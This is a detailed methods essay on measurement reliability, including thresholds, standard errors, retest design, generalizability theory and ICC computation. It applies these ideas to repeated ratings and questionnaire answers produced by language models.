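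Limits of agreement also have a drawback, because they don't show whether the agreement is good enough. *Understanding Bland Altman analysis* stresses that the method only defines the limits and that users must decide beforehand, on clinical or other grounds, which limits they can accept. Bland and Altman make much the same point, noting that a difference of 10 litres a minute would not affect how a doctor treats a patient, but a difference of 100 probably would. A large part of the appeal of a 0.80 cut-off is that it spares people this decision.

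### How wrong a single score may be

In *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015) argue that reliability is a characteristic of a group, and that judging the precision of one person's score requires the standard error of measurement. Researchers often cite textbooks for the advice that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90, but Sijtsma and van der Ark call this advice "misguided".

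Reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, so different pairs of variances can give the same coefficient. For example, two models might apply the same marking scheme in two schools. In the first school, the standard error is 0.3 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. In the second, where the pupils are more mixed, the standard error is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The reliability is 0.80 in both. But if the pass mark is 3.5, an essay with a true score of 4.1 fails about 2% of the time in the first school and 16% of the time in the second.

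One coefficient can also apply to a set of essays with very different errors. Suppose the error standard deviation is 0.1 for half the essays and 0.41 for the other half. The average error variance is 0.09, as before, and the reliability is still 0.80. About 95% of ratings fall within 0.2 points of the true score in the first half and within 0.8 points in the second. If the harder-to-rate essays are near the pass mark, the coefficient overstates the precision of the ratings where decisions are close. The overall standard error of 0.3 also understates the error there, so the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* recommend separate standard errors for different score levels, especially around a cut score.

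Late in life, Lee Cronbach, who gave alpha its name, also considered a coefficient a crude device. He thought the standard error of measurement was the most important thing to report about an instrument.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Nunnally, whose case for 0.90 started from the standard error. However, he expressed that error as a fraction of the standard deviation, and a third of a standard deviation varies in points from group to group. The criticism applies fully to people who quote his number without his reasoning.

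The coefficient is still useful, because a small standard error means little by itself. A model that gave every essay a 3 would have a standard error of zero, but its ratings would contain no information about the essays. The coefficient would reveal this, since it depends on true variance and ratings that never differ have none. Coefficients also have no units, so they allow at least a rough comparison between a model that rates from 1 to 5 and one that rates from 0 to 100. It makes sense to ask for both numbers, and to rely on the standard error when the question is about a particular essay.

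Using a standard error correctly also takes some care. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, recommends drawing a band around each score and says such bands can help in comparing scores, but warns against reading too much into approximate ones. The difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. If each rating has a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, so two essays have to be more than about 0.8 points apart for their order to be reasonably safe. A teacher who compares two bands of ±0.3 by eye would accept a smaller gap.

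*The Comedy of Measurement Errors* goes further. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors* reports that misreadings of these intervals are pervasive, even in authoritative works on measurement, and it separates two kinds of error that people confuse. The standard error of measurement describes how observed scores scatter around a known true score. Users face the opposite problem, since they know the observed score and want the true one. High observed scores are more often lucky than unlucky, so the best estimate lies closer to the average:

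estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

The typical error of an estimated true score is the standard error of estimation, which equals the standard error of measurement multiplied by the square root of the reliability. For example, if an essay is rated 4.5 in a group that averages 3.0, and the reliability is 0.80, the estimated true score is 3.0 + 0.80 × 1.5 = 4.2. Its standard error is 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 4.7. The familiar calculation, 4.5 ± about 0.6, gives 3.9 to 5.1, which exceeds the top of a five-point scale.

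### Memory, real change and the interval between tests

A true score is an average over independent repetitions of a test, which people can't supply because they remember the first one. Sijtsma and van der Ark describe the usual way around this, a thought experiment in which someone "brainwashes" the person before each new attempt. A real retest doesn't erase the person's memory, and Barrett lists memory of earlier answers as one of three things that can affect the result, along with random error in the test and real change in the person.

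Memory and change push the correlation in opposite directions. If the instrument's reliability is the same on both occasions, the expected result is:

retest correlation = reliability × correlation between the two true scores + (1 − reliability) × correlation between the two errors

With no change and no memory, the correlation between true scores is 1, the correlation between errors is 0, and the formula gives the reliability. Real change lowers the correlation between true scores if people change by different amounts, and memory raises the correlation between errors.

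The next table applies the formula to an imaginary mood questionnaire with a reliability of 0.70. The numbers in the two middle columns are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect as memory fades and moods change.

| Interval | Correlation between true scores | Correlation between errors | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Two weeks | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
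| Six months | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The same questionnaire would comfortably pass a cut-off of 0.80 after an hour and fail it after two weeks. The two-week figure of 0.71 is close to the real reliability partly because the remaining memory happens to offset the change. A researcher who sees only that figure can't tell whether memory and change offset each other or were both absent. Barrett likewise says that only further careful studies can separate the causes of a poor retest result.

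Sijtsma and van der Ark report that retest estimates of reliability are usually much lower than estimates from other methods. This suggests that, at the intervals researchers typically choose, change between tests lowers the coefficient more than memory raises it. But the opposite could be true in a particular study, especially one with a short interval and a short, memorable questionnaire.

A change that is the same for everyone does not alter the correlation, so Bland and Altman also check the average difference between repeat measurements, which should be near zero. If it clearly isn't, they would not use the data to assess repeatability, because either the first measurement has influenced the second or measuring has changed the thing measured. Their smaller meter passed this check, with an average rise of only 3 litres a minute.

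Researchers can partly remedy these problems by using a second version of the test, so that nobody can repeat a remembered answer, or by retesting separate groups after different intervals to see how the correlation falls. The cause of a low correlation also doesn't always matter. A school that tests children in January and assigns them to classes in July needs scores that still hold after six months. If the correlation over that period is 0.56, the school has a problem whether the test is noisy or the children have changed. Despite his objections, Barrett considers repeatability over a relevant period the only measure of reliability worth having.

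### Reported values that pile up at 0.70

Even a sound coefficient becomes harder to interpret if researchers have worked to get it over a line. Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, looked for signs of this in three very large collections of published alphas:

| Source | Alpha values | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Journals of the American Psychological Association | More than 30,000 | More than 74,000 articles |
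| Industrial and organisational psychology journals | More than 89,000 | More than 14,000 articles |
| PsycTests, a database of psychological measures since 1894 | More than 67,000 | More than 60,000 measures |

If researchers reported whatever they found, the number of alphas should change smoothly across values, with no jump at a round number. Hussey and colleagues checked the three common thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and found robust evidence of an excess of values at 0.70 that legitimate measurement practices could not explain. According to Lee, the ratio at 0.70 was between 1.60 and 1.71. In this kind of test, the ratio compares the number of values just above a threshold with the number just below it, and a smooth distribution would give a ratio close to 1. Lee says the excess also occurs at 0.80 and 0.90, but Hussey and colleagues claim it only for 0.70 in their abstract.

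Hussey and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is publication bias, where studies with low alphas stay unpublished. They call the other α-hacking, by analogy with adjusting an analysis until its result is statistically significant. For example, a researcher can drop questions until alpha passes 0.70. The resulting scale partly fits chance patterns in that sample, so its alpha will probably be lower in the next one.

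Pike and Hudson openly describe how Pike developed a questionnaire on social workers' values. She removed the question whose removal raised alpha most, recalculated, and repeated this until no removal helped. She did this separately in three samples and was left with a different number of questions each time. Many test developers would regard this as normal practice, and it needn't involve any bad faith.

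Lee's 889 public data sets show reliability before anyone has chosen what to report. For three kinds of measure, including work attitudes and differences between individuals, Lee compared 236 of these data sets with an earlier survey of published alphas. In the published survey, 6.8% of alphas were below 0.70 and 29.0% were below 0.80, compared with 14.8% and 40.3% of the alphas Lee calculated from the raw data. Selective reporting could explain the gap, but so could a difference in quality, because the published survey covered established instruments and the public data sets include whatever people chose to share. These data can't show which explanation is right, and there are too few of them to check whether freshly calculated alphas also pile up at 0.70.

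Whether a data set passes the cut-off also depends on which coefficient researchers report. Lee calculated a lenient coefficient, for scores that the software has pulled towards the group average, and a strict one, for scores left as they are. About 30% of the data sets fell below 0.80 by the lenient coefficient and 52% by the strict one, though some of that gap comes from differences between the two software packages Lee used. Most researchers report whichever coefficient their program prints without deliberately choosing it, and a reader who sees "reliability 0.83" usually can't tell which kind it is.

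Nudging a scale's alpha over the 0.70 cut-off does little to mislead readers about that scale. An alpha of 0.71 is barely better than one of 0.69, since the standard errors are 0.54 and 0.56 of a standard deviation. The practice does more damage to the literature as a whole, because a reader who sees hundreds of scales just above 0.70 will form too high an opinion of how well the field measures things. Hussey and colleagues propose more transparency, standard protocols, and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a measurement plan before they collect data. They don't conclude that thresholds should be abandoned.

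Their evidence concerns alpha and doesn't show whether retest correlations cluster in the same way. Researchers have fewer questions to drop in a retest, and repeating one takes more work, but they can still raise the correlation by picking a short interval or a varied sample. Repeating ratings with a language model takes little effort. Suppose ten prompts all have a true run-to-run correlation of 0.75, and someone tries each on its own set of 30 essays. The chance that at least one reaches 0.80 is about 95%, and the best of the ten is typically near 0.85. If a report mentions only that prompt, readers can't distinguish it from one whose true correlation is above 0.80.

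## Whether running a model again counts as a retest

Researchers who run a model several times often borrow the term "test-retest reliability" and its cut-offs from psychology. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded the same exams four times. The paper calls the consistency of the grades test-retest reliability and compares an intraclass correlation of 0.99 with Koo and Li's threshold of 0.90 for "excellent". *Elder-Sim* (2026) applies similar labels to simulated elderly people, whose questionnaire answers come from a language model.

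Reliability can be calculated the same way for machine ratings as for human ones. The term "test-retest reliability" and the labels attached to its cut-offs may or may not fit, depending on what the model is doing and which conditions change between runs.

### Rating essays and answering questionnaires

Some researchers have a model score essays or other outside material to learn about that material. Others give the model a personality questionnaire to learn about the model itself, asking for instance whether it worries a lot or enjoys parties. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, separates these roles because they need different evidence.

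When a model rates essays, a second run is close to the intra-rater case described earlier. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) uses the term "intrarater reliability" when models mark a whole data set again, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses it for models that judge other models' answers.

Reliability requires differences between the things measured, but the questionnaire case, unlike the essay case, measures only one thing, the model. Suppose a model completes an extraversion questionnaire five times and scores 3.6, 3.8, 3.7, 3.9 and 3.5. All of this variance is between runs, so there is no true variance to compare it with. The standard deviation of 0.16 points is useful to know, but a reliability cut-off of 0.80 can't be applied to it.

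For this situation, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends describing the spread of scores over many complete runs. The researcher might do 5 to 100 runs, or continue until the 95% confidence interval for the average is within 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

Another solution is to measure many models and treat them like a sample of people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with 50 models. Three questions appeared twice with identical prompts, and the models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases. The correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.55. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over 35 questions that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the correlation between the averages was 0.915. The two correlations can differ this much because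 averaging over many questions cancels much of the noise in single answers. The higher one shows that the averages can distinguish these 50 models, but not how consistently any one model answers a single question.

### The case for transfer

The definition of reliability does not require scores to come from a person. Lee and Harris stress that a true score is an average over replications, not the real amount of some quality in someone's head. Anything that produces scores repeatedly has such an average and some scatter around it, so the variance ratio means the same thing for a model as for a teacher.

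Models may satisfy the theory's assumptions better than people do. In *Test "Reliability"*, Cronbach (1947) pointed out that a physicist who measures a metal rod ten times can assume that the rod keeps its length and that no measurement affects the next. Psychologists can assume neither, because people change between tests and the first test may change them. Cronbach wrote that successive psychological measurements are "rarely independent", and concluded that nobody can directly observe reliability if it means agreement between independent retests.

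Rating an essay with a fixed model is much more like measuring the rod. The essay doesn't change, and in a fresh context the model has no access to its previous rating. Each new session therefore achieves the "brainwashing" that was only hypothetical for Sijtsma and van der Ark. Since neither memory nor real change distorts the retest correlation, it equals the reliability.

Researchers who retest people have to wait long enough for them to forget their earlier answers, but not so long that the trait being measured changes. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), 92 people answered a new questionnaire again after one week and another 122 after two weeks. The researchers chose these intervals to limit how much people would remember. Two runs of a model can start a second apart or at the same time.

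Cronbach distinguished four coefficients that people called "the reliability". One was the "hypothetical self-correlation", the correlation between identical, independent tests taken simultaneously. It was hypothetical because no person can take the same test twice at once without one attempt affecting the other. Two parallel runs of a model come very close to meeting these conditions, so the correlation between their ratings approximates this coefficient.

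Whether the runs are independent still depends on how the user sets them up. Lin's workflow paper advises against using web interfaces for reliability tests, because memory and custom instructions can carry information from one session to another. It also warns about response caching, where software saves an answer and returns it when the same request is repeated. The major providers weren't doing this when Lin wrote, but a researcher's own software might. Two runs with the same random seed would also share their random draws. In each case, the errors would be correlated and the coefficient would be too high.

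### The case against transfer

Runs of a model are independent of each other, which makes a rerun convenient but also makes it an easy test to pass. A person who takes a questionnaire twice in two months has good and bad days in between, and learns and forgets things. If the scores still agree, the questionnaire has measured something that lasts. A model with fixed weights does not change between runs. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a retest correlation of 1.00 for models that returned identical text every time, and calls this "code-stability".

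How much this matters depends on the model's role. A school doesn't want a grader's mood to affect essay grades, so a model's lack of moods is an advantage there. Someone who claims that a model has a stable personality needs more evidence than agreement between two runs, because the same weights produced both sets of answers.

Cronbach noted that the hypothetical self-correlation is normally the largest of his four coefficients because it doesn't count changes over time as error, whereas a retest of people over several weeks does. A model that scores 0.85 over two simultaneous runs has therefore passed an easier test than a questionnaire that scores 0.85 over two months, and giving both the same label by the same cut-off overstates the model's reliability.

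Some evidence suggests that time affects models too. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a physics problem to one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. They scored all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and found daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores for each set of ten answers. They suggest that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy, but they could not observe this.

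The 20% needs context because single answers varied much more than the rhythms did. Their standard deviation was 0.26, and by a rough calculation the rhythms account for only one or two per cent of their variance. The study also covers only one model and one problem, and the model was solving the problem, not rating anything. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two runs on the same afternoon represent the whole week.

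A second objection is that users can raise or lower the coefficient by changing the model's temperature, while psychologists have no comparable way to make people more consistent. In the earlier example of one essay with four possible ratings, the error variance was about 0.13 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.41 at 1.0 and 0.73 at 2.0. If every essay had the same error variance as this one and the true variance stayed at 0.36, the reliability would be 0.73, 0.47 and 0.33. At temperature zero it could reach 1.00.

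Lowering the temperature is legitimate if the user will keep it low in practice, since the ratings do become more repeatable. But it can also hide how close a decision was. Suppose a model gives one essay a 51% chance of a 4 and a 49% chance of a 3, and gives another essay the opposite chances. At temperature 1, their true scores are 3.51 and 3.49. At temperature zero, the first essay gets a 4 in every run and the second a 3. The difference has grown from 0.02 points to a full point, and the coefficient includes all of it as true variance. Lin's review also points out that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

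The third objection is that mistakes the model repeats in every run can raise the reliability. In the essay example, the true variance is 0.36, the error variance is 0.09 and the reliability is 0.80. Suppose the model also gives long essays a bonus that is unrelated to their quality and has a variance of 0.04. Because it gives the bonus in every run, the reliability rises to 0.40 / 0.49, or 0.82, even though the ratings are worse. Lee and Harris confirm the general rule that the variance of a systematic bias counts as true-score variance.

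*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a real example with a related coefficient, internal consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, yet their internal consistency was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Errors scattered at random would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the model's errors clustered within particular questions and answers, which kept it higher. According to Zhu, one judge with one prompt contributes no separate variance, so its repeated errors merge with the real differences between answers.

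Something similar can happen with questionnaires that a model encountered in training. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models answered related questions consistently in standard questionnaires, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers looked at how likely the models were to generate various responses. The consistency may therefore come from recognising the questionnaire's wording. Starting a fresh context removes the previous run but doesn't remove the effect of training. That effect is the same in every run, so it becomes part of the true score and, strictly speaking, doesn't violate independence between runs.

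People also repeat their mistakes, so this objection applies to human retests. It is more serious for models because people use one model in place of many raters. If one model marks every essay in a national exam, any preference it has for long or short essays affects all the results. If twenty teachers share the marking, some will favour long essays and others short ones, so their preferences partly cancel out in the overall results.

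### Which conditions may change

Cronbach addressed the same difficulty with human observers. He wrote that comparing several judgements by one observer tests "this measuring instrument used by this man". Comparing judgements by several observers tests the instrument as used by different people, so each observer's constant error counts against the instrument's reliability. Neither comparison is generally the correct one. The same is true of a model, except that many more conditions can change.

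| What changes between the two sets of ratings | Names in use | What the comparison adds as error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | Test-retest, intra-rater, sampling stability | Random choice of words, rounding |
| The day | Test-retest over an interval | Server load, unannounced updates |
| The provider or interface | No settled name | Different software, settings and hidden instructions |
| The prompt wording | Parallel forms, perturbation stability | Sensitivity to phrasing and layout |
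| The model version | Version stability, sometimes test-retest | Effects of further training |
| The model | Inter-rater | Disagreement between models |

Methodological papers on language models in psychology mostly agree that running a model again with the same prompt and settings counts as a retest. Lin's workflow paper, which circulated as a preprint in 2025, defines test-retest reliability as consistency across independent runs of this kind. It uses "parallel-forms reliability" for prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. A third category, "parameter and version stability", covers model updates and changes in settings such as temperature. Lin considers this category new because classical test theory never needed it.

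Lin's review, whose first version is also from 2025, uses a more traditional definition, in which the same instrument is given to the same entity on separate occasions, and requires the model version and settings to be identical. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by using "sampling stability" for repeated runs of one prompt and "perturbation stability" for changes in seemingly irrelevant details.

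Other papers make different distinctions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes test-retest reliability simply as consistency over time. It also notes that some researchers treat a model as a population of possible respondents, while others treat it as a single individual and study how its answers change with the wording or the order of the options. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) classifies as test-retest a study that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same personality questionnaire before and after an update. Average scores did not change significantly, but by the definitions in Lin's workflow paper this is evidence of version stability rather than test-retest reliability.

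An interval of several weeks can also mix several of these conditions. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave models the same dilemmas again after three to four weeks and used the percentage of unchanged choices as its test-retest figure. On a commercial service, low agreement could come from an update as easily as from the random instability it is supposed to indicate. Because of this risk, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran its main experiments on the researchers' own hardware with a frozen copy of the model. Otherwise, differences between simulations on different days could not have been attributed to random sampling alone.

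Several companies may host the same open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and the choice of provider can affect a retest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran models from DeepSeek and Qwen through two fixed providers each, and states that its results describe the models as served by that mixture. The interface also matters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the repeat agreement of one GPT-5.4 model on a test of common-sense reading was 95.9% through the developer interface and 77.5% through the chat interface. For Claude Haiku on the same test, the figures were 92.5% and 91.3%. A retest through the developer interface may therefore be a poor guide to what users of the chat website will see.

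Changes in wording often affect models' answers more than one would expect. Lin's review describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, rephrased personality questionnaires and found that models' answers were highly sensitive to the changes. A model can give the same answer every time it is asked one version of a question and still answer another version differently.

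Cronbach recommended that reports always name the interval, as in "the coefficient of stability over one week", rather than give a plain "coefficient of stability", because there are indefinitely many such coefficients. The equivalent for machine ratings would be to report, for example, a reliability of 0.91 across runs on one day, with one model version and one prompt. That is clumsier than "test-retest reliability was excellent", but readers can see from it what they can expect to reproduce.

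### How generalizability theory separates the sources of error

Classical test theory has a single error term, so an investigator who varies both the run and the wording gets one number for the combined effect. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and his colleagues first set out in full in 1972, divides the error by source. Each condition that may vary is called a facet. The investigator first collects ratings under several combinations of conditions and estimates how much variance each facet contributes. The investigator then uses these estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, such as one with more prompts and fewer runs.

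Suppose a model rates a large set of essays, using several wordings of the same marking instructions and several runs with each wording. The analysis gives these invented variance components:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.60 | Lasting differences between essays, whatever the wording |
| Item-by-wording | 0.15 | Some essays do better with one wording, others with another |
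| Run error | 0.05 | Differences between runs with the same wording |

The item-by-wording component is the least familiar. If one prompt mentions grammar first and another mentions argument first, a well-argued essay with poor spelling might average 3.6 with the first prompt and 4.4 with the second, while a neat essay with a weak argument might average 4.4 and 3.6. The average over all essays may be the same with both prompts, but the ranking of the essays changes.

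The total variance is 0.80. If the wording stays fixed, its effect on each essay is the same in every run, so it counts as part of the essay's true score:

reliability with fixed wording = (0.60 + 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.94

If the results have to hold across wordings, the same 0.15 counts as error:

reliability across wordings = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

Both numbers describe the same ratings, but the first is the expected correlation between two runs with the same prompt, and the second is the expected correlation between two runs with different prompts. By the common labels, the ratings' reliability falls from excellent to less than good, even though the model and the essays are the same. The standard error rises from √0.05, or 0.22 points, to √0.20, or 0.45 points.

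The components also show how to improve the ratings. Averaging over several ratings divides each error component by the number of different conditions it has been averaged over:

reliability across wordings = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15 / wordings + 0.05 / total ratings)

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Ratings per essay | Reliability across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
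| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.97 |

With a single prompt wording, reliability cannot exceed 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80, even after a million runs. Three ratings, each from a differently worded prompt, give a higher reliability.

These calculations concern how the essays are ranked. A wording can also make the model stricter with every essay, which matters if there is a pass mark. Lee and Harris explain that the theory has a separate "dependability coefficient" that includes these shifts in the error. If differences in strictness between wordings had a variance of 0.10, the dependability of a single rating would be 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67.

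Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a larger example with artificial data, in which three models rate 120 written requests using four prompts, with five runs per prompt. Agreement between runs of the same model and prompt is typically 0.93, but the reliability of one rating across prompts and models is 0.74. Running one combination of model and prompt five times raises this to 0.78, while using four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raises it to 0.88. The example shows that reliability can be very high between runs but mediocre across prompts and models, and that lowering the temperature would not close the gap. Because Kishore invented the variances, it can't show how large these effects are in practice.

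### Deciding what to hold fixed

Whether the prompt's wording should count as fixed depends on what the scores are for, so no statistical test can determine it. A company that sorts customer complaints with one permanent prompt may only need the same complaint to get the same label tomorrow, so 0.94 is the relevant figure. A researcher who reports that one group of students writes better than another is making a claim about the students, so 0.75 is the better guide if the result would disappear with an equally sensible prompt.

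The answer also depends on which prompts count as equally sensible. Kishore would allow changes to the order of the criteria or the requested output format, but treats a prompt with an extra criterion as a different instrument. Including such a prompt would inflate the error, and using near-identical paraphrases would hide it. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent before anyone collects ratings.

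In real data, wording can matter much less than the choice of model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%, as did wording by itself, although differences in how the judges reacted to the prompts added 12.4%. These are shares of the variance in an average over many responses, where the noise in single ratings largely cancels out, so they are not directly comparable with the components in the essay example. Still, they suggest that testing only repeated runs may miss most of the uncertainty in the average.

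Researchers disagree about whether to treat the model as a fixed or random factor. Messing treats it as fixed, because people choose a judge model deliberately and rarely want to generalise to all possible models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats seven AI raters as a random sample from a larger universe of raters. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as fixed raises the reliability of the full set of prompts and models from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then represent only those three models' ratings.

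Treating models as fixed is usually more honest when a study includes only a few. Kishore's estimate of the variance in strictness between models is 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.14. The interval is so wide because three models are far too few to estimate a variance. They are also hardly a random sample. Many models were trained on overlapping text, so three that agree about an essay may all be making the same mistake.

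## How to run a repeat study and compute the coefficient

A repeat study of machine ratings needs a set of items, a fixed rating procedure and at least two runs. The investigator has to decide most of this before collecting ratings, including how to handle replies with no usable rating.

### Collecting the ratings

The first step is to choose items that vary as much as those the model will rate in real use, because the coefficient depends on that variation. A school could use a random sample of last term's essays, since a hand-picked mix of excellent and terrible ones would inflate the coefficient. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of models as graders, left two answer sheets out of its agreement statistics because they were so easy to tell apart that they would have inflated the results.

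Next, the investigator fixes and records the prompt, the model version and the settings. Anyone who wants to try several prompts should do so beforehand on other items, so that the final coefficient isn't just the luckiest of several attempts. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) set a useful example of record-keeping in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English, and stored the exact model identifier, language, item and run number with every raw answer. They left the temperature at each provider's default, which is reasonable if users will do the same, but recording the value is safer because the provider may change it. They also recorded dates, so they could warn readers that differences between their two prompts, sent more than two months apart,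 might partly reflect changes in the models.

The model then rates every item in each run, with a new conversation for each rating. Two runs are enough to calculate a coefficient. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) recommends at least three human raters per subject for an accurate estimate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), on tests of code-writing models, suggests a pilot with two or three runs before paying for more.

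If money is limited, more items usually help more than more runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show this for a model's average score on a benchmark. In their example, 400 attempts spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than the same number spread over ten. The reliability coefficient behaves similarly. If the true reliability is 0.80, a standard approximation gives these standard errors for 400 ratings:

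| Items | Runs | Standard error of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.077 |

### Refusals and malformed outputs

Some requests will produce a refusal, an empty reply or a number that isn't on the scale. These belong in the record, with their raw text, because users will get them too and they often affect some items much more than others. In Zhu's study of science answers, 30 of the 210 replies did not contain ten readable verdicts. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, including every reply for two of them. At a pass mark of five out of ten, the model correctly passed or failed 92.8% of the answers with readable verdicts. Over all 210 answers, the figure is 85.2% if an unreadable reply counts as a fail and 79.5% if it counts as a wrong decision. The released data do not include the raw replies, so readers can't tell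 whether the model refused, ran out of space or used the wrong format.

Shao and colleagues repeated each failed request up to four times and kept the first valid answer. Still, 13.3% of their items had no valid answer, with rates ranging from 1.9% for one Gemini model to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures exclude failures that a later attempt fixed, so anyone who sends each request only once would see more failures. A repeat study should follow the same retry rule as the intended use and report how many first attempts failed.

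Replacing a failed rating with a number can badly distort the coefficient on a rating scale. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and errors as wrong answers, which makes sense when an answer can only be right or wrong. But if a model refuses to rate the same few essays in every run and the investigator enters each refusal as 0, those zeros inflate the reliability just as a few very weak essays would.

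*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) avoids this problem by first analysing whether each run made a genuine attempt at the task, and then analysing the scores of the runs that did. For machine ratings, this would mean reporting how many items failed in each run and whether the same ones failed every time, then calculating the coefficient from the valid ratings.

### What each statistic counts as error

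Suppose a model gives five essays the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one run and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 in the next. Both runs average 3, but the second is less spread out, with a variance of 1.0 instead of 2.5. The covariance is 1.5. With only two runs, the Pearson correlation and the consistency form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) differ only in how they combine the two variances:

Pearson correlation = covariance / √(variance 1 × variance 2) = 1.5 / √(2.5 × 1.0) = 0.95

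consistency ICC = covariance / average of the two variances = 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86

By the usual labels, the Pearson correlation is excellent and the ICC is only good. The ICC is lower because its formula includes the second run's narrower spread as error, whereas the difference in spread doesn't affect the Pearson correlation.

For more than two runs, software calculates the ICC from mean squares, which are estimates of variance from different sources:

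consistency ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

Here k is the number of runs. MSR, the mean square for items, is k times the variance of the items' average ratings. MSE is the mean square for the error left after removing differences between items and between runs. In the example MSR is 3.25 and MSE is 0.25, so the result is again 3.00 / 3.50 = 0.86. The absolute-agreement form adds (k / n) × (MSC − MSE) to the denominator, where n is the number of items and MSC is the mean square for runs. MSC grows when the runs' average ratings differ.

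Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two ratings of the same essay, which is 0.4 here. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all pairs of the ten ratings, which is 3.11. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 3.11 = 0.87. Exact agreement is the share of essays that received the same rating in both runs, which is three out of five.

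The table compares these statistics for the original ratings and for a version in which every second-run rating is one point higher.

| Statistic | What counts as error | Original ratings | Second run one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Scatter around any rising straight line | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consistency ICC, or ICC(3,1) | Scatter and changes of spread | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, or ICC(2,1) | Scatter, changes of spread and constant shifts | 0.88 | 0.68 |
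| One-way ICC, or ICC(1,1) | All differences between runs, without separating shifts from scatter | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for numerical ratings | All differences, with large ones weighted more heavily | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Exact agreement | Any difference, however small | 60% | 20% |

In the original ratings, the absolute-agreement ICC is slightly higher than the consistency ICC because the two runs have exactly the same average, whereas random error would normally make the averages differ. With only five essays, the difference between the two ICCs is not meaningful.

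In the usual ICC notation, the first number identifies the statistical model and the second is 1 for a single rating or k for an average of k ratings. Koo and Li count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used, along with the software. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) favours alpha because it handles missing ratings and different kinds of scale, but the investigator has to choose and report the kind of scale. If 1 to 5 were treated as unordered categories, every disagreement would count equally and the same ten ratings would give an alpha of 0.53.

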